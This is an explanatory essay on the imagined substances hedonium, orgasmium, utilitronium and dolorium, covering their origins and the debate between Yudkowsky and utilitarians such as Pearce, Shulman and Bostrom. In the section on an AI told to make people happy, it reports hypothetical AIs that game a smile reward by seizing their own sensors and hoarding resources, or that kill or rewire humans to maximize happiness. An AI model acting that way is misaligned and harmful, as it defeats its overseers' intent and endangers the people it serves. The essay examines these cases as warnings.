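# Orgasmium, hedonium, utilitronium and dolorium: matter optimized for pleasure or pain

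## What the four words mean and where they came from

Orgasmium, hedonium, utilitronium and dolorium are imaginary materials, each arranged to produce as much as possible of one thing. Orgasmium and hedonium would produce pleasure, dolorium would produce pain, and utilitronium would produce whatever a given set of goals counts as valuable. Nobody knows how to make any of them. The words come from online discussions among utilitarians, transhumanists (people who want technology to remake the human condition) and writers on artificial intelligence. They use the words to test theories on which only one kind of thing has value, by imagining a galaxy in which every atom has been used to make that thing. Some utilitarians think a galaxy of hedonium would be the best possible outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who founded the forum LessWrong, uses orgasmium as an example of a future gone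 wrong.

### The definitions

The "-onium" ending follows computronium, an older futurist word for matter arranged to do as much computing as possible. *Utilitronium*, an entry by Vladimir_Nesov, PeerInfinity and ignoranceprior in the wiki that LessWrong shares with the AI Alignment Forum, similarly defines utilitronium as fairly homogeneous matter optimized for utility instead of computing power. Utility here is the number that a utility function gives to each possible state of the world. States an agent prefers get higher numbers, and the numbers need not track anybody's feelings. The wiki's example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible, so its utilitronium is paperclips.

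Orgasmium has to feel something. LessWrong describes it as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness, in a constant state of supreme bliss. On the old wiki, the orgasmium page, which PeerInfinity created, for a time only redirected to utilitronium. One contributor objected that utilitronium is matter that maximizes its creator's utility and need not be sentient, while orgasmium is matter that itself experiences maximum utility. Nesov replied on 19 January 2011 that the redirect had only been a stopgap, and that the contributor must have meant bliss or happiness rather than utility, because utility isn't necessarily something anyone experiences. For example, a universe of paperclips could maximize a paperclip maximizer's utility function without containing anyone who could enjoy it.

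Hedonium is close in meaning to orgasmium, and many people treat the two as synonyms. *Hedonium*, on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, defines it as the arrangement of the universe's resources optimized for producing pleasurable experience. Hedonium is thus defined by a quantity to maximize, whereas orgasmium is defined by a condition, bliss with little else going on in the mind. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) points out that a utilitarian who wants the most pleasure wants the largest sum, which might come from a huge number of mild pleasures instead of fewer intense ones. Hedonium of that sort would poorly match the "supreme bliss" of orgasmium.

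Dolorium is the opposite of hedonium. Knutsson quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes it as hardware "optimized to produce maximum pain per unit of energy".

Writers do not use these words consistently. According to the EA Forum entry, some people use utilitronium to mean hedonium, while others use it for whatever a theory takes to be the ultimate bearer of value, such as satisfied preferences in preference utilitarianism. The philosopher David Pearce (2019) uses it in the first sense in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, to mean matter and energy optimized for raw bliss.

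Pearce also explains the term "utilitronium shockwave", which means the conversion of all reachable matter into utilitronium as fast as physics allows. Von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from the material they find, would carry out the conversion. A probe would reach a star system, make more probes, send them onward and turn the remaining matter into utilitronium. From a distance, the process would look like a front expanding at close to the speed of light. Pearce imagines it crossing the Galaxy, then the local cluster of galaxies, then the supercluster. The accelerating expansion of the universe would probably carry everything else out of reach, though he adds that cosmology is unsettled enough for this to change. The idea isn't specific to pleasure, since a paperclip maximizer with good enough probes would start a shockwave too.

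### The ethical theories behind the words

Hedonism, as a theory of value, is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Knowledge, friendship and freedom have value only so far as they bring pleasure or prevent pain. Accepting hedonism does not commit anyone to filling the universe with pleasure, since a hedonist might care only about their own life.

The goal of classical utilitarianism is to maximize P − N, where P is all the pleasure there will ever be and N is all the pain. Pleasure and pain count equally, no matter who feels them.

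Negative utilitarianism gives priority to reducing suffering. In the weak form that Knutsson describes, pleasure still counts but pain counts for more, so the quantity becomes P − wN, with w greater than 1. The absolute form leaves out P. Pearce describes a negative utilitarian of this kind, who believes that intelligent agents have no ethical duties left once they have phased out the biology of suffering. Someone with that view has no reason to make hedonium but a strong reason to prevent dolorium.

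### From a simple goal to a uniform substance

An AI told to "maximize happiness" might, as LessWrong's editors put it, tile the universe with hedonium. It would repeat one arrangement of matter rather than create many kinds of happy creature, because total happiness is highest when all matter takes the form that yields the most happiness per unit. The same reasoning applies to an AI told to maximize paperclips.

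Suppose that value is additive, so that two equal pleasures are worth exactly twice as much as one, even if they are identical. Variety then adds no value. If resources are also limited and some designs turn them into pleasure more efficiently than others, an agent that cares only about the total will move all resources to the most efficient design, because they would produce less pleasure in any other.

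Take three designs, with invented numbers. Design A yields 1 unit of pleasure per joule of energy, B yields 5 and C yields 8, and there are 900 joules to spend. Write a, b and c for the joules that go to each. The total is

a + 5b + 8c, where a + b + c = 900.

Splitting the 900 joules evenly gives 300 + 1,500 + 2,400 = 4,200 units. Each joule moved from A to C adds 7 units, and each joule moved from B to C adds 3, so the best plan is to give C everything, for 7,200 units. The same plan would be best with a supercluster's worth of energy. Even if B yielded 7.99 units per joule, just under C's 8, the maximizer would build none of it.

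The argument is valid, but people dispute its assumptions. Knutsson doubts that pleasure and pain come in quantities that can be added, subtracted or counted per joule, and he thinks people who talk of such sums should explain what a unit is. One academic proposal defines the unit as a just noticeable difference, the smallest change in pleasure that a subject can detect. Knutsson replies that it is unclear what would count as a just noticeable difference in purpose-built hardware, and that a machine with a great many of them might seem like a cheat, without feeling anything we would recognize as great pleasure or pain. If he is right, the 1, 5 and 8 in the example may not measure anything.

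A uniform substance can also be complex. It follows from the arithmetic that the maximizer will repeat the best design, but not that the design is simple. When PeerInfinity first described utilitronium, in the page history of Ruby, ignoranceprior and colleagues (2010), one of the most likely forms for a classical utilitarian was computronium running simulated minds, each enjoying the highest pleasure a mind can have. Those minds could have rich inner lives. The "limited consciousness" of orgasmium requires a further premise, that memory, perception and thought use resources without adding enough pleasure to justify them. Pearce gives one reason to believe something similar. Intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad signals, so a mind whose reward never varies has no use for intelligence and cannot sustain it. This is plausible, but how minds produce pleasure is an empirical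 question that nobody has answered.

The example also treats energy as the scarce resource and assumes that C takes no more to build than B. In *The potatium shockwave*, the economist Philip Trammell (2019) considers what happens if each improvement in an experience takes more resources than the last. Suppose a robot probe spreading through space needs one year to bring a planet up to a standard worth 5 units and four years to reach 8. In four years it can finish one planet worth 8 units, or four planets worth 20 in total. While fresh planets are easy to reach, the total therefore grows faster if the robots settle for mediocre experiences and move on. Trammell finds that when time is limited and further expansion brings diminishing returns, the best plan generally shifts back toward higher quality. So even a strict maximizer of total pleasure might spend a long time making something well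 short of hedonium.

### Adding a reward for variety

The uniform answer can also fail because the goal changes. Suppose the goal includes a bonus for each different design that exists, and one joule is enough for a design to count as existing. Giving B its joule loses 3 units of pleasure, and giving A its joule loses 7. If the bonus is 2 units, C still gets everything. If the bonus is 100, the maximizer will build all three, but it will spend only one joule on A, one on B, and the other 898 on C.

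A different sort of reward has a much larger effect. Suppose that repetition dulls value, so that each further joule spent on a design adds less than the last. A simple way to write this is to replace the joules with their square roots:

√a + 5√b + 8√c.

The best plan now divides the energy in proportion to the squares of the yields, 1 to 25 to 64, so A gets 10 joules, B gets 250 and C gets 640.

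| Joules for A, B and C | Score when pleasure simply adds up | Score when repetition dulls value |
|---|---|---|
| 300, 300, 300 | 4,200 | 242 |
| 0, 0, 900 | 7,200 | 240 |
| 10, 250, 640 | 6,380 | 285 |

On the second scoring rule the uniform plan does worst of the three, behind even the thoughtless equal split. (The two columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

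According to the wiki's entry on utilitronium, no homogeneous organization of matter will have optimal utility for more complex values. Complexity alone does not seem to be enough to rule one out. Suppose a goal counts pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and adds up the scores of separate communities. Friendship takes at least two people, so the best design may be as large as a village, but the maximizer will still find the village with the highest score per joule and copy it everywhere. Copying one design everywhere stops being optimal when the value of another copy depends on what already exists. Many people's values are probably like that, which may be what the wiki's editors had in mind.

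Years before that entry existed, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a similar repair to hedonism in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004). He argued that "Cosmic Hedonism", the aim of maximizing all the happiness in the cosmos, faces the problem of the "universal orgasm", a single wave of joy in which mind, life and humanity might no longer exist. He proposed maximizing growth as well as happiness, where growth means an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. This asks for more than the square-root rule does, because a fixed mixture of A, B and C, however well balanced, would stop growing once it was complete.

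Goertzel admitted that happiness and growth can't always both be maximized, so someone has to choose how to weight them, and different weights lead to different worlds. If growth got too little weight, the result would again be close to the universal orgasm. He also did not expect the two aims to preserve humanity, since humans are far from maximally happy and something else could replace them. He therefore added a third aim, choice, which would let sentient beings choose unhappiness or stagnation.

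### The history of the words

Goertzel's essay from February 2004 shows that people were discussing the idea before the earliest firm dates for the words. He also cites emails to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky ran, in which a poster called Metaqualia argued for futures with less concern for humanity. One account says that orgasmium and utilitronium originated on lists like SL4 and the older Extropians list. This is plausible, but nobody has established who coined either word or when.

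The word "orgasmium" can be traced to Yudkowsky's essays on "fun theory", which try to say what would make a very long future worth living. The index in LessWrong's *Fun Theory* dates one of them, *High Challenge*, to 19 December 2008. In the comments on that essay, one reader describes people "made into orgasmium" who would never want it to stop. In the comments on another, *Complex Novelty*, a reader who isn't horrified by orgasmium complains that Yudkowsky keeps mentioning it as if it should be horrifying, which implies that his audience already knew the word. The comments are less reliable evidence for the date, because readers were still adding them to *High Challenge* in 2025.

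Utilitronium has a firmer date. PeerInfinity created its LessWrong page on 7 June 2010, noting that the word was not on Wikipedia and was hard to find through Google, but that the concept came up in LessWrong comments. So the idea, and probably the word, was older than the page. Nesov rewrote the page on 14 July and added the remark about complex values, according to the log shared by Ruby and colleagues.

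Hedonium and dolorium both appear in Shulman's essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, published on his blog on 24 March 2012. The EA Forum entry credits him with introducing hedonium, and an earlier version said that he also defined dolorium. The entry cites a book from 2014, so this credit was given well after the essay appeared, and an older use in a forgotten thread would not be very surprising. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used hedonium in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. LessWrong's editors have since renamed their orgasmium page "Hedonium" and kept "orgasmium" as an alternative name.

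## Yudkowsky's case against a future of orgasmium

Yudkowsky's objection to orgasmium starts with an argument about pills in his November 2007 essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, which doesn't use the word "orgasmium". He recalls a talk by the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Afterwards Yudkowsky told Stock that such pills were probably possible, but that he wouldn't take them. Stock replied that they would be far more fun than doing science. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be, "so I'll make sure never to take them". If hedonism is true, his refusal is a mistake, at least when the pills have no side effects and nobody else needs the discoveries.

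### Joy without a discovery

Yudkowsky accepts that happiness is valuable and that people can care about others' happiness as well as their own. But he denies that the things that make us happy matter only because of the happiness they bring.

Yudkowsky argues that although people tend to do what makes them happy, happiness need not be their only reason for doing it. Suppose he gets a headache while writing a blog post and takes ibuprofen. He values the reduction in pain, but he may have taken the ibuprofen mainly for another reason, such as finishing the post. For all value to reduce to happiness, happiness would have to be the only consequence that matters in every decision. Yudkowsky, who recalls the point from a paper by Sober and Wilson, calls this a tough standard to meet.

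This removes a bad argument for hedonism but doesn't show that hedonism is false. For that, Yudkowsky relies on the pill example. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is real and someone enjoys it. Achievement alone isn't enough, because he sees no value in a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody will ever look. Nor is enjoyment alone, because it would disturb him if people retreated into simulated worlds and fell in love with characters who had no minds, even if they never found out. He wouldn't enter such a world himself, even if a pill would make him forget that he had. He also cares whether people reached their happiness by their own efforts or a hidden puppet master arranged it for them. At the end of the essay, he declines to become a pleasure center in a vat, which closely resembles orgasmium.

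The phrase "full value" leaves open how much joy is worth by itself. Let D be the amount of real discovery in a life and J the amount of joy. Here are three ways to combine them, again with invented numbers.

| Rule | Scientist (D = 10, J = 10) | Pill-taker (D = 0, J = 1,000) | Discovery nobody enjoys (D = 10, J = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D + J | 20 | 1,000 | 10 |
| D × J | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| J + D × J | 110 | 1,000 | 0 |

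Yudkowsky has to reject the first rule, because it gives value to a discovery that nobody enjoys. The second matches his refusal of the pill. But the third also fits much of what he says: discovery without joy is worthless, and a given amount of joy is worth more when the discovery is real. Under that rule, taking the pill would still be better if it gave enough joy, and a galaxy of orgasmium would contain a lot of joy. To reject orgasmium, he needs something like the second rule, which gives almost no value to any amount of joy with nothing real behind it.

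### An AI told to make people happy

Yudkowsky uses the word orgasmium in *Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness*, posted on 30 August 2008 in reply to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, whose proposal he had quoted in *Magical Categories*. Hibbard wanted to build simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, then use what they learned to reward a more intelligent machine when people are happy. He thought a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than any human does, so tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces would not fool it.

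Yudkowsky's first worry is that smiles can have causes other than happiness. A weak AI rewarded for smiles can get them only by making people happy, so it will seem to work when tested. A superintelligent one could manufacture whatever object counts as a smile and takes the fewest resources to make. Or it could take control of its own sensors and feed itself pictures of smiles, gathering as many resources as possible so that it could keep doing so.

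Suppose the designers fix this by having the AI model the world and maximize the happiness in it, whatever its sensors show. The AI then needs a definition of happiness. People labeling examples as "happy" or "not happy" would probably never think to include a tiny agent consisting mostly of a reward center that represents a large number, so their labels wouldn't settle whether such an agent counts as happy.

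Yudkowsky then supposes that the designers somehow give the AI exactly the human concept of happiness. Orgasmium enters his argument only at this point. The AI might rewire everyone's brains for maximum happiness forever, or replace everyone with "orgasmium gloop". It might also kill all the humans and replace them with other sentient creatures that don't mind being happy in a jar. Killing them would not conflict with its goal, which is to promote happiness and includes no penalty for death, because the dead are not unhappy.

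Yudkowsky answers the objection that none of this is real happiness with a thought experiment. A parent's daughter has left on a one-way trip to the Hercules supercluster. The parent is proud of her but will almost certainly never hear from her again. Then an accident destroys her ship. An AI that values only happiness has no reason to tell the parent. If the parent was truly happy before the accident, it would be strange to say that this happiness ended because of an event light-years away that the parent knows nothing about. Someone who says so is using "happiness" to mean "whatever is good", and an AI with that goal would still need to be told what is good.

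An AI steering toward ever more happiness might remove human knowledge from the world without disliking truth or even noticing the loss. Similarly, when the chess computer Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov, their moves kept changing the difference between the number of pieces on white squares and the number on black squares, though neither player cared about it.

In the post, Yudkowsky predicts what an AI would do and judges that the result would be bad. Hedonists would also consider a universe of manufactured smiles a disaster, since it need not contain any pleasure, and they would say the same of a universe of tiny agents that feel nothing. Yudkowsky and hedonists disagree only about the last case, where the AI has the right concept of happiness and maximizes it.

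Readers challenged the prediction. One doubted that an AI could master molecular engineering while remaining naive about what humans want. Another replied that it might know what they want and not care. That is correct, but it doesn't show that designers will fail to make an AI care. A third expected many AIs, each with reasons to stop any rival from taking over the world. If that reader is right, perhaps nobody will ever make orgasmium, but that doesn't affect whether it would be good. One can also accept the whole prediction and welcome it, as a fourth reader suggested by asking, "Why not just bite the bullet and say yes?"

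### Boredom and the fragility of value

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (January 2009) lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three he would put first if he had to name a few human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. He wants novelty that teaches something, but he doesn't want people to tire of everything. Breathing is repetitive, and so is thinking if you describe it abstractly enough, so he wants the novelty at the levels in between. Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever, with slightly different colors each time, wouldn't count. Boredom of this kind works like the square-root rule described earlier, since each new copy of an experience adds less than the one before.

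Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent doesn't need boredom to make it look for better options. A paperclip maximizer would spend some of its resources looking for better methods, and as the search turned up less and less, it would shift those resources to repeating the best method it had. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly describes a mind that works out when unexplained things are worth investigating and then investigates them without any passion for it. So intelligent aliens might lack our taste for novelty. Yudkowsky imagines them forever playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they have ever found. If they don't fear life becoming too simple, he writes, "they'll just collapse themselves into orgasmium" instead.

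The economist Robin Hanson asked in the comments whether this was the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that when they want something new, such as a car, they want it as a sign of status. Another reader suspected that these people's lives are more varied than they appear, and that they would find real repetition unbearable. Hanson may well be right that Yudkowsky overstates how much people want to learn. But this gives little support to a future of orgasmium, because the people Hanson describes want money, status and sex, and orgasmium would have no use for money or status and no sexual partner.

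Yudkowsky generalized the point on 29 January 2009 in *Value is Fragile*. He argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail. He imagines three minds, each with nearly all of human values. One lacks boredom and replays a single optimized experience until the end of time. Another has the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third makes real discoveries, but it isn't conscious and nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky says he isn't sure such a mind is possible. He thinks that more than one such loss could make the future nearly worthless, but not that every such loss would.

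Yudkowsky would be content with a future unlike the present, even a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he thinks valuable things exist only because agents that value them act to create them, so if a component of value drops out of those agents' goals, nothing will bring it back. On his account, a good future has conscious beings who enjoy varied experiences, learn, choose freely, and care about something beyond their own pleasant feelings. He gives the details in his essays on fun theory.

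Yudkowsky says that he is mainly stating a conclusion, and that the argument for it relies on about three-quarters of his posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The conclusion is easiest to accept for a universe of paperclips, which contains nothing people care about. Orgasmium is a harder case because it contains an enormous amount of one thing they do care about, pleasure. The mind that replays its best experience and the mind that only feels it has helped a friend are both enjoying themselves. Someone would call their futures nearly worthless only if they already thought that enjoyment is worth very little without novelty or a connection to reality, as it is under the D × J rule, and a hedonist has no reason to grant that.

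### Readers who would take the pill

One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to collapse into orgasmium, at least after we had met our other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

A commenter on the 2007 essay compared Yudkowsky's position to expecting depressed people to work through their depression, and experience the joy of overcoming it, when a pill could cure them. This is a fair challenge to the idea that happiness is worth more when people have earned it, since few would withhold the cure so that patients could earn their recovery. But as another reader answered, depression also makes it hard to accomplish anything, so the cure gives people back much more than pleasure. A cured patient can see real friends and do real work. Stock's pill would make its user feel they had discovered something when they hadn't, and the comparison with medicine doesn't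 address that difference.

The most careful reply came from a commenter called Toby. He accepted hedonism but rejected psychological hedonism, the theory that people ultimately aim at their own happiness. On his view, Yudkowsky could fight to avoid the pill and still have a better life if someone slipped it into his drink. Toby agreed that Yudkowsky had shown that he cares about things other than happiness, but wasn't convinced he had shown that anyone should. Another reader asked what use a morality is if it doesn't motivate you. That question doesn't undermine Toby's distinction, since people often fail to want what would be good for them.

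Toby also gave positive reasons for hedonism. He argued that we often wouldn't still want something if it brought no happiness, and he suspected that people who say they would haven't really managed to imagine the happiness away. He also thought that things that never affect a person's mental states can't make their life better or worse. Yudkowsky uses the example of the lost ship to challenge this belief, so the two start from conflicting intuitions.

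The hedonist can also try to explain away the intuition against the pill. One commenter called changing his thoughts with chemicals a form of suicide, because it would replace the thought pattern that was him. Another suggested that a desire to go on existing as oneself might fully explain the aversion to giving oneself over to bliss. A third proposed that art and science helped our ancestors attract mates by showing off their abilities, and that we lose interest in goals that become too easy because nobody can show off by achieving them.

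If people recoil from orgasmium because they fear losing themselves, their reaction is a reason not to turn people into it, but a much weaker reason not to make it from a lifeless asteroid, since nobody would lose anything. An evolutionary explanation of the reaction is a weaker ground for discounting it, because evolution also explains why we like pleasure, and few people take that as a reason to stop valuing pleasure.

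One of the readers' test cases avoids the question of losing oneself. In the first scenario, someone important to you dies. In the second, they live, but a change to your brain makes you believe that they died. You feel equally bad either way, yet most people would choose the second. This counts against the view that only your own happiness matters. But a classical utilitarian also prefers the second scenario, because that person is alive and may be happy. A utilitarian likewise regrets the death of the daughter on the ship as much as anyone, and disagrees with Yudkowsky only about whether there is any value in your knowing about it.

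### Making orgasmium without permission

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that killing people and replacing them with happier creatures is wrong for reasons that don't depend on what the creatures are like. ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer.) He thinks discussions of AI risk too easily become a "battle of the preferred-patterns", in which the AI would tile the universe with paperclips, the utilitarian with hedonium, and Yudkowsky with fun. Human bodies are an inefficient use of atoms for any of these purposes, so anyone who cares only about the pattern has a reason to take the bodies apart.

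Carlsmith thinks decent people have different goals from Clippy and also, unlike Clippy, give some weight to what others want, even others with very different values. He imagines a community of law-abiding humans who love paperclips and fill their own garages with them. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. By the same reasoning, it would probably let consenting adults use their own resources to become orgasmium. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay similarly did not object to people wireheading themselves (stimulating their brains' pleasure centers directly) but firmly objected to anyone forcing it on others.

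This criticism applies more to a picture that Yudkowsky's rhetoric encourages than to his considered views. Carlsmith acknowledges that the humans in Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* look for ways to preserve an alien species' culture even while stopping the aliens from eating their children, and that Yudkowsky wanted the makers of a powerful AI to give all of humanity a say in the future.

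The choice of pattern matters even when everyone is tolerant. Carlsmith extends his example so that the paperclip lovers come to control most of the future's resources without breaking a law or hurting anyone. Everyone else keeps an ample backyard, and the paperclip lovers turn the distant galaxies into paperclips. He still considers this a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from murder. He thinks it is more like losing a race to settle empty land than being invaded. If the peaceful majority loved orgasmium instead, the galaxies would at least be full of pleasure, and a classical utilitarian would say nothing had been wasted.

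## The utilitarian case for hedonium

Classical utilitarianism started as an ethic for legislators, and Pearce thinks the duty to convert the world into utilitronium is a "disguised implication" that appears only once technology is advanced enough. The argument requires four premises: pleasure is the only good; it can be added up across individuals; creating new pleasure is good even when it does nothing for anyone who already exists; and matter, whether in human beings or lifeless rock, can produce far more pleasure than it does now. If all four are true, turning a lifeless planet into hedonium increases the total good. So does converting an inhabited planet, if the hedonium produces more pleasure than the inhabitants would have had.

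A contributor to Felicifia, a discussion forum for utilitarians, wrote that if Pearce's plan to abolish suffering succeeded, a classical utilitarian would still have most of the work to do.

### Does pleasure add up?

Most people who picture a galaxy of hedonium don't want it. The essay *hedonium is ai alignment* tries to persuade them that they do, without assuming that there are objective moral facts. It compares them to Jack, who must choose between a large pile of $1 bills and a smaller pile of $100 bills but is too far away to read the numbers. He takes the larger pile because he assumes it is worth more.

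The author thinks people make the same mistake about variety. Five seconds at a beach followed by five at a waterfall may seem better than ten seconds at the beach, even if every moment feels equally good. People who prefer the first may be adding a little excitement for the change of scene, but that excitement is already included in how good each moment feels. Without this double counting, the two should seem equal. By the same reasoning, a life spent staring at a blank wall in the greatest possible bliss would be better than a fairly happy middle-class life of the same length.

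This is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about repetition, because it is hard to imagine a repeated pleasure that never gets dull. But the author also tries to prove that value must be a simple sum, and the proof fails. It starts from the premise that a complete list of the experiences in a scenario describes the scenario completely. Anything that makes the scenario better must then be on the list, and the author concludes that experiences cannot gain or lose value in combination. That last step is wrong, because the list also shows how the experiences compare with each other. Anyone can tell from the lists alone that "beach, waterfall" is more varied than "beach, beach". The square-root rule discussed earlier also uses only information on the list. A hedonist may find it natural that pleasure adds up, but this remains an assumption.

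### The cost of delay and the cost of restraint

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) describes suns heating empty rooms and unused energy disappearing into black holes. An advanced civilization could have used these resources to support worthwhile lives, and the longer such a civilization takes to develop, the fewer resources remain.

One utilitarian concluded in an EA Forum post that a hedonium shockwave should take priority over almost any other cause. The author accepted that the technology might be centuries or millennia away, but thought that even slightly raising the odds of a shockwave would outweigh nearly anything else a person could achieve.

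A commenter replied that someone with this goal should still work on human survival and better spaceflight, and leave time for people to work out whether hedonium is a good idea. A simple calculation supports this. If the resources we could reach are lost at a steady rate over a billion years, each year of delay loses a billionth of the total, so reducing the chance of losing everything by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years. A utilitarian who sees a 1% chance of having made a ruinous mistake, and who expects to discover it by thinking for longer, should be willing to wait a very long time.

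Settling for less than the best future loses much more value than reaching it late. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025), writing with Fin Moorhouse, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at a time, all very happy and free, with no war and little animal suffering. This might still fall far short of the best feasible future. A galaxy full of flourishing could be worth billions of times as much as a future confined to the solar system. And if conscious experience is all that matters, even a huge civilization of friendship and achievement might waste resources that could have supported "happiness machines".

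How much value a future would waste by making little hedonium depends on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice the resources put to the same use are worth twice as much. If hedonium yields 1,000 units of value per unit of resources and the best human civilization yields 1, a future that spends 1% of its resources on hedonium and 99% on civilization gets only about 1.1% of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one, which here would require spending about half of all resources on hedonium.

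MacAskill and Moorhouse define quantities of value through gambles. If one future is more than twice as good as another, then an even chance of getting it or extinction is better than getting the other for certain. With the numbers above, even a 1-in-500 chance of all hedonium, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed civilization. They add that taking such a gamble might still be wrong, for instance because it imposes huge risks on other people. Many readers will take this implication as a reason to reject linear hedonism, and a committed utilitarian will reply that our intuitions about numbers this large are unreliable.

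The same reasoning can count against hedonium. If well-being also requires things like knowledge and friendship, a universe of happiness machines would lose almost all its potential value. MacAskill thinks it would be a great mistake to commit today to any one vision of the ideal future.

### How much better than humans could digital minds be?

I made up the factor of 1,000, but Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give reasons to expect a large one. They write about "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom never use the word "hedonium", and many of the minds they describe would reason and make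 decisions.

Digital minds could need little energy to run. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also be copied quickly, so their numbers could grow until hardware ran out. They could run thousands of times faster than a brain, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year, though the extra speed would require more hardware.

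They might also enjoy themselves more. Evolution gave us pleasure to motivate behavior that helped our ancestors reproduce, so we enjoy food less as our hunger fades, and boredom limits nearly every other pleasure. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay defending engineered happiness, says that people who seek bliss through drugs fail because the effect shrinks with each use and stopping brings on the opposite feeling. Electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers apparently avoid both problems, which suggests that the limits come from how our brains regulate pleasure rather than from pleasure itself.

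Shulman and Bostrom speculate that digital minds could experience pleasure beyond the human range. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, whereas no single meal affects its reproduction as much per second. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, and an engineer designing digital minds would not have to copy that imbalance.

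*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse individuals with groups. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but rapid copying creates a large population without making any one member better at using resources. This distinction matters for deciding who has the strongest claim to resources, but a classical utilitarian considers only total well-being.

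The case for digital minds doesn't depend on hedonism. If well-being consists in getting what you want, a designer could build minds with wishes that are trivial to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. If friendship and knowledge also contribute to well-being, digital minds might have more of those too. The case for Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion is therefore stronger than the case for hedonium, since only hedonists have a reason to remove everything except pleasure.

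Someone can resist both conclusions by denying that we have any reason to create happy beings. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". A serious problem with the strict form of this view is that it implies we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Weaker versions give existing people extra weight but leave some reason to create new happiness, and with a whole universe available, that reason may be enough to support both conclusions.

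### Stripping the mind down, and leaving a preserve

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might get from digital minds to hedonium. It would build computers that use matter as efficiently as possible and run minds in states of euphoria on them. It would then remove any mental faculties that pleasure didn't require, possibly including memory, perception, language and planning, and leave little but the reward circuits. The AI could simulate those circuits without the details of individual neurons, look up the results of common calculations in a table, or have many minds share most of their machinery. Bostrom thinks such methods could greatly increase the pleasure produced from a given amount of resources, but says it is unclear how desirable this would be.

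Later in the book he considers telling an AI to do what humanity would want, within the limits of what is morally permissible. If the true morality requires the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering, no other outcome is permissible, and the AI might convert the whole accessible universe into hedonium. We would probably all die, since simulating human brains isn't the most efficient way to make pleasure.

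Bostrom suggests setting aside a preserve, perhaps the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years, while a hundred billion other galaxies are turned into hedonium. He is inclined to prefer this, and thinks the preference is compatible with giving morality great weight, though not absolute priority. Utilitarians online have made similar proposals. One LessWrong commenter who hoped for a hedonium shockwave wrote that even hardcore utilitarians could accept leaving the living a planet, a solar system or a galaxy. The EA Forum post on hedonium as a cause suggested converting only matter outside solar systems that contain life, partly as a hedge in case pleasure isn't all that matters.

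In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the mathematician Häggström (2014) objects that the hedonium elsewhere is irrelevant, because the other galaxies are the same whether or not we keep the Milky Way as a preserve. The preserve has to be judged by what happens inside it. Suppose it holds 10^24 thriving beings where there could have been 10^45 even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, choosing the preserve would be far worse than every other wrong ever committed on Earth. Pointing to the other galaxies would be like excusing a murder on the grounds that seven billion people are still alive. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but denies that this preference gives morality great weight.

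Häggström is right on the utilitarian's own premises, because losing one galaxy is just as bad when there are many others. But he imagines a person who can choose between the two futures, and fractions matter to someone who can't be sure of getting the future they prefer. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, the last option is about 99.99% as good as the best one. By ordinary human standards, it may be over 90% as good as giving humans everything, because even a tiny share would be astronomical wealth.

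If the two sides would otherwise fight, each with an even chance of winning everything, each could expect about half of what it wants, even if the fight destroyed nothing. The split gives one side 99.99% of what it wants and the other perhaps 90%, so both should accept it. The split is also much more generous than Bostrom's preserve, since 0.01% of a hundred billion galaxies is ten million galaxies.

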